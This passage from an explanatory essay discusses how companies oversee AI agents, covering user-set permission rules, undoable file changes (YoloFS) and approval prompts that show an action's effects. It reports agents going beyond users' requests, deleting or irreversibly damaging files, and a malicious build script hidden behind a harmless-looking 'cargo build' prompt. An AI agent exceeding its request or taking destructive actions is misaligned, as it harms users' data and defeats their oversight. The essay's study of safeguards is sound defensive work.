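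Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

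The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excess activity. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Eighteen actions may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence on fatigue. It suggests that a company should settle some questions in advance, for example by never letting an agent delete a production database, instead of setting every rule to "ask".

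#### Making mistakes easier to undo

If the company can reverse an action, it can allow it without approval and correct the occasional mistake. Citigroup reversed the $81 trillion error within hours because it was an entry between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, and no money left the bank. The Revlon payment had gone to outside lenders, so Citibank needed their agreement or a court order to get the money back.

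*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data, or another irreversible effect. The paper's file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes for the user to review and also lets the agent inspect and undo them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and the user was interrupted less.

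A mistake can be undone only if somebody notices it in time. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where the timing was known. In the rest they found out later or not at all, so a grace period such as Railway's 48 hours may end before they notice. Some effects can never be undone, such as those of an agent sending a password to a stranger. The approval prompt could show whether an action is recoverable, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, so that people can save their attention for the actions that aren't.

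#### Showing effects instead of commands

In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent asks to run `cargo build`, an ordinary command for building a program. The project uses a malicious library whose build script secretly reads the user's login key and changes the command-line settings. The user has no reason to refuse a prompt that shows only `cargo build`, but would have one if shown the effects of a provisional run.

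The best support for this approach is that bad approvals fell from 55.0% with a short description to 24.2% with the ledger. Most of that fall came from showing people the details, the restriction and the history, so a company without a monitor could get much of the benefit from a good log. But 24.2% is still high for a check on irreversible actions. A manager could also make only 108 decisions an hour with the ledger, compared with about 220 with the short description, so a company that shows effects will usually have to reduce the number of requests as well.
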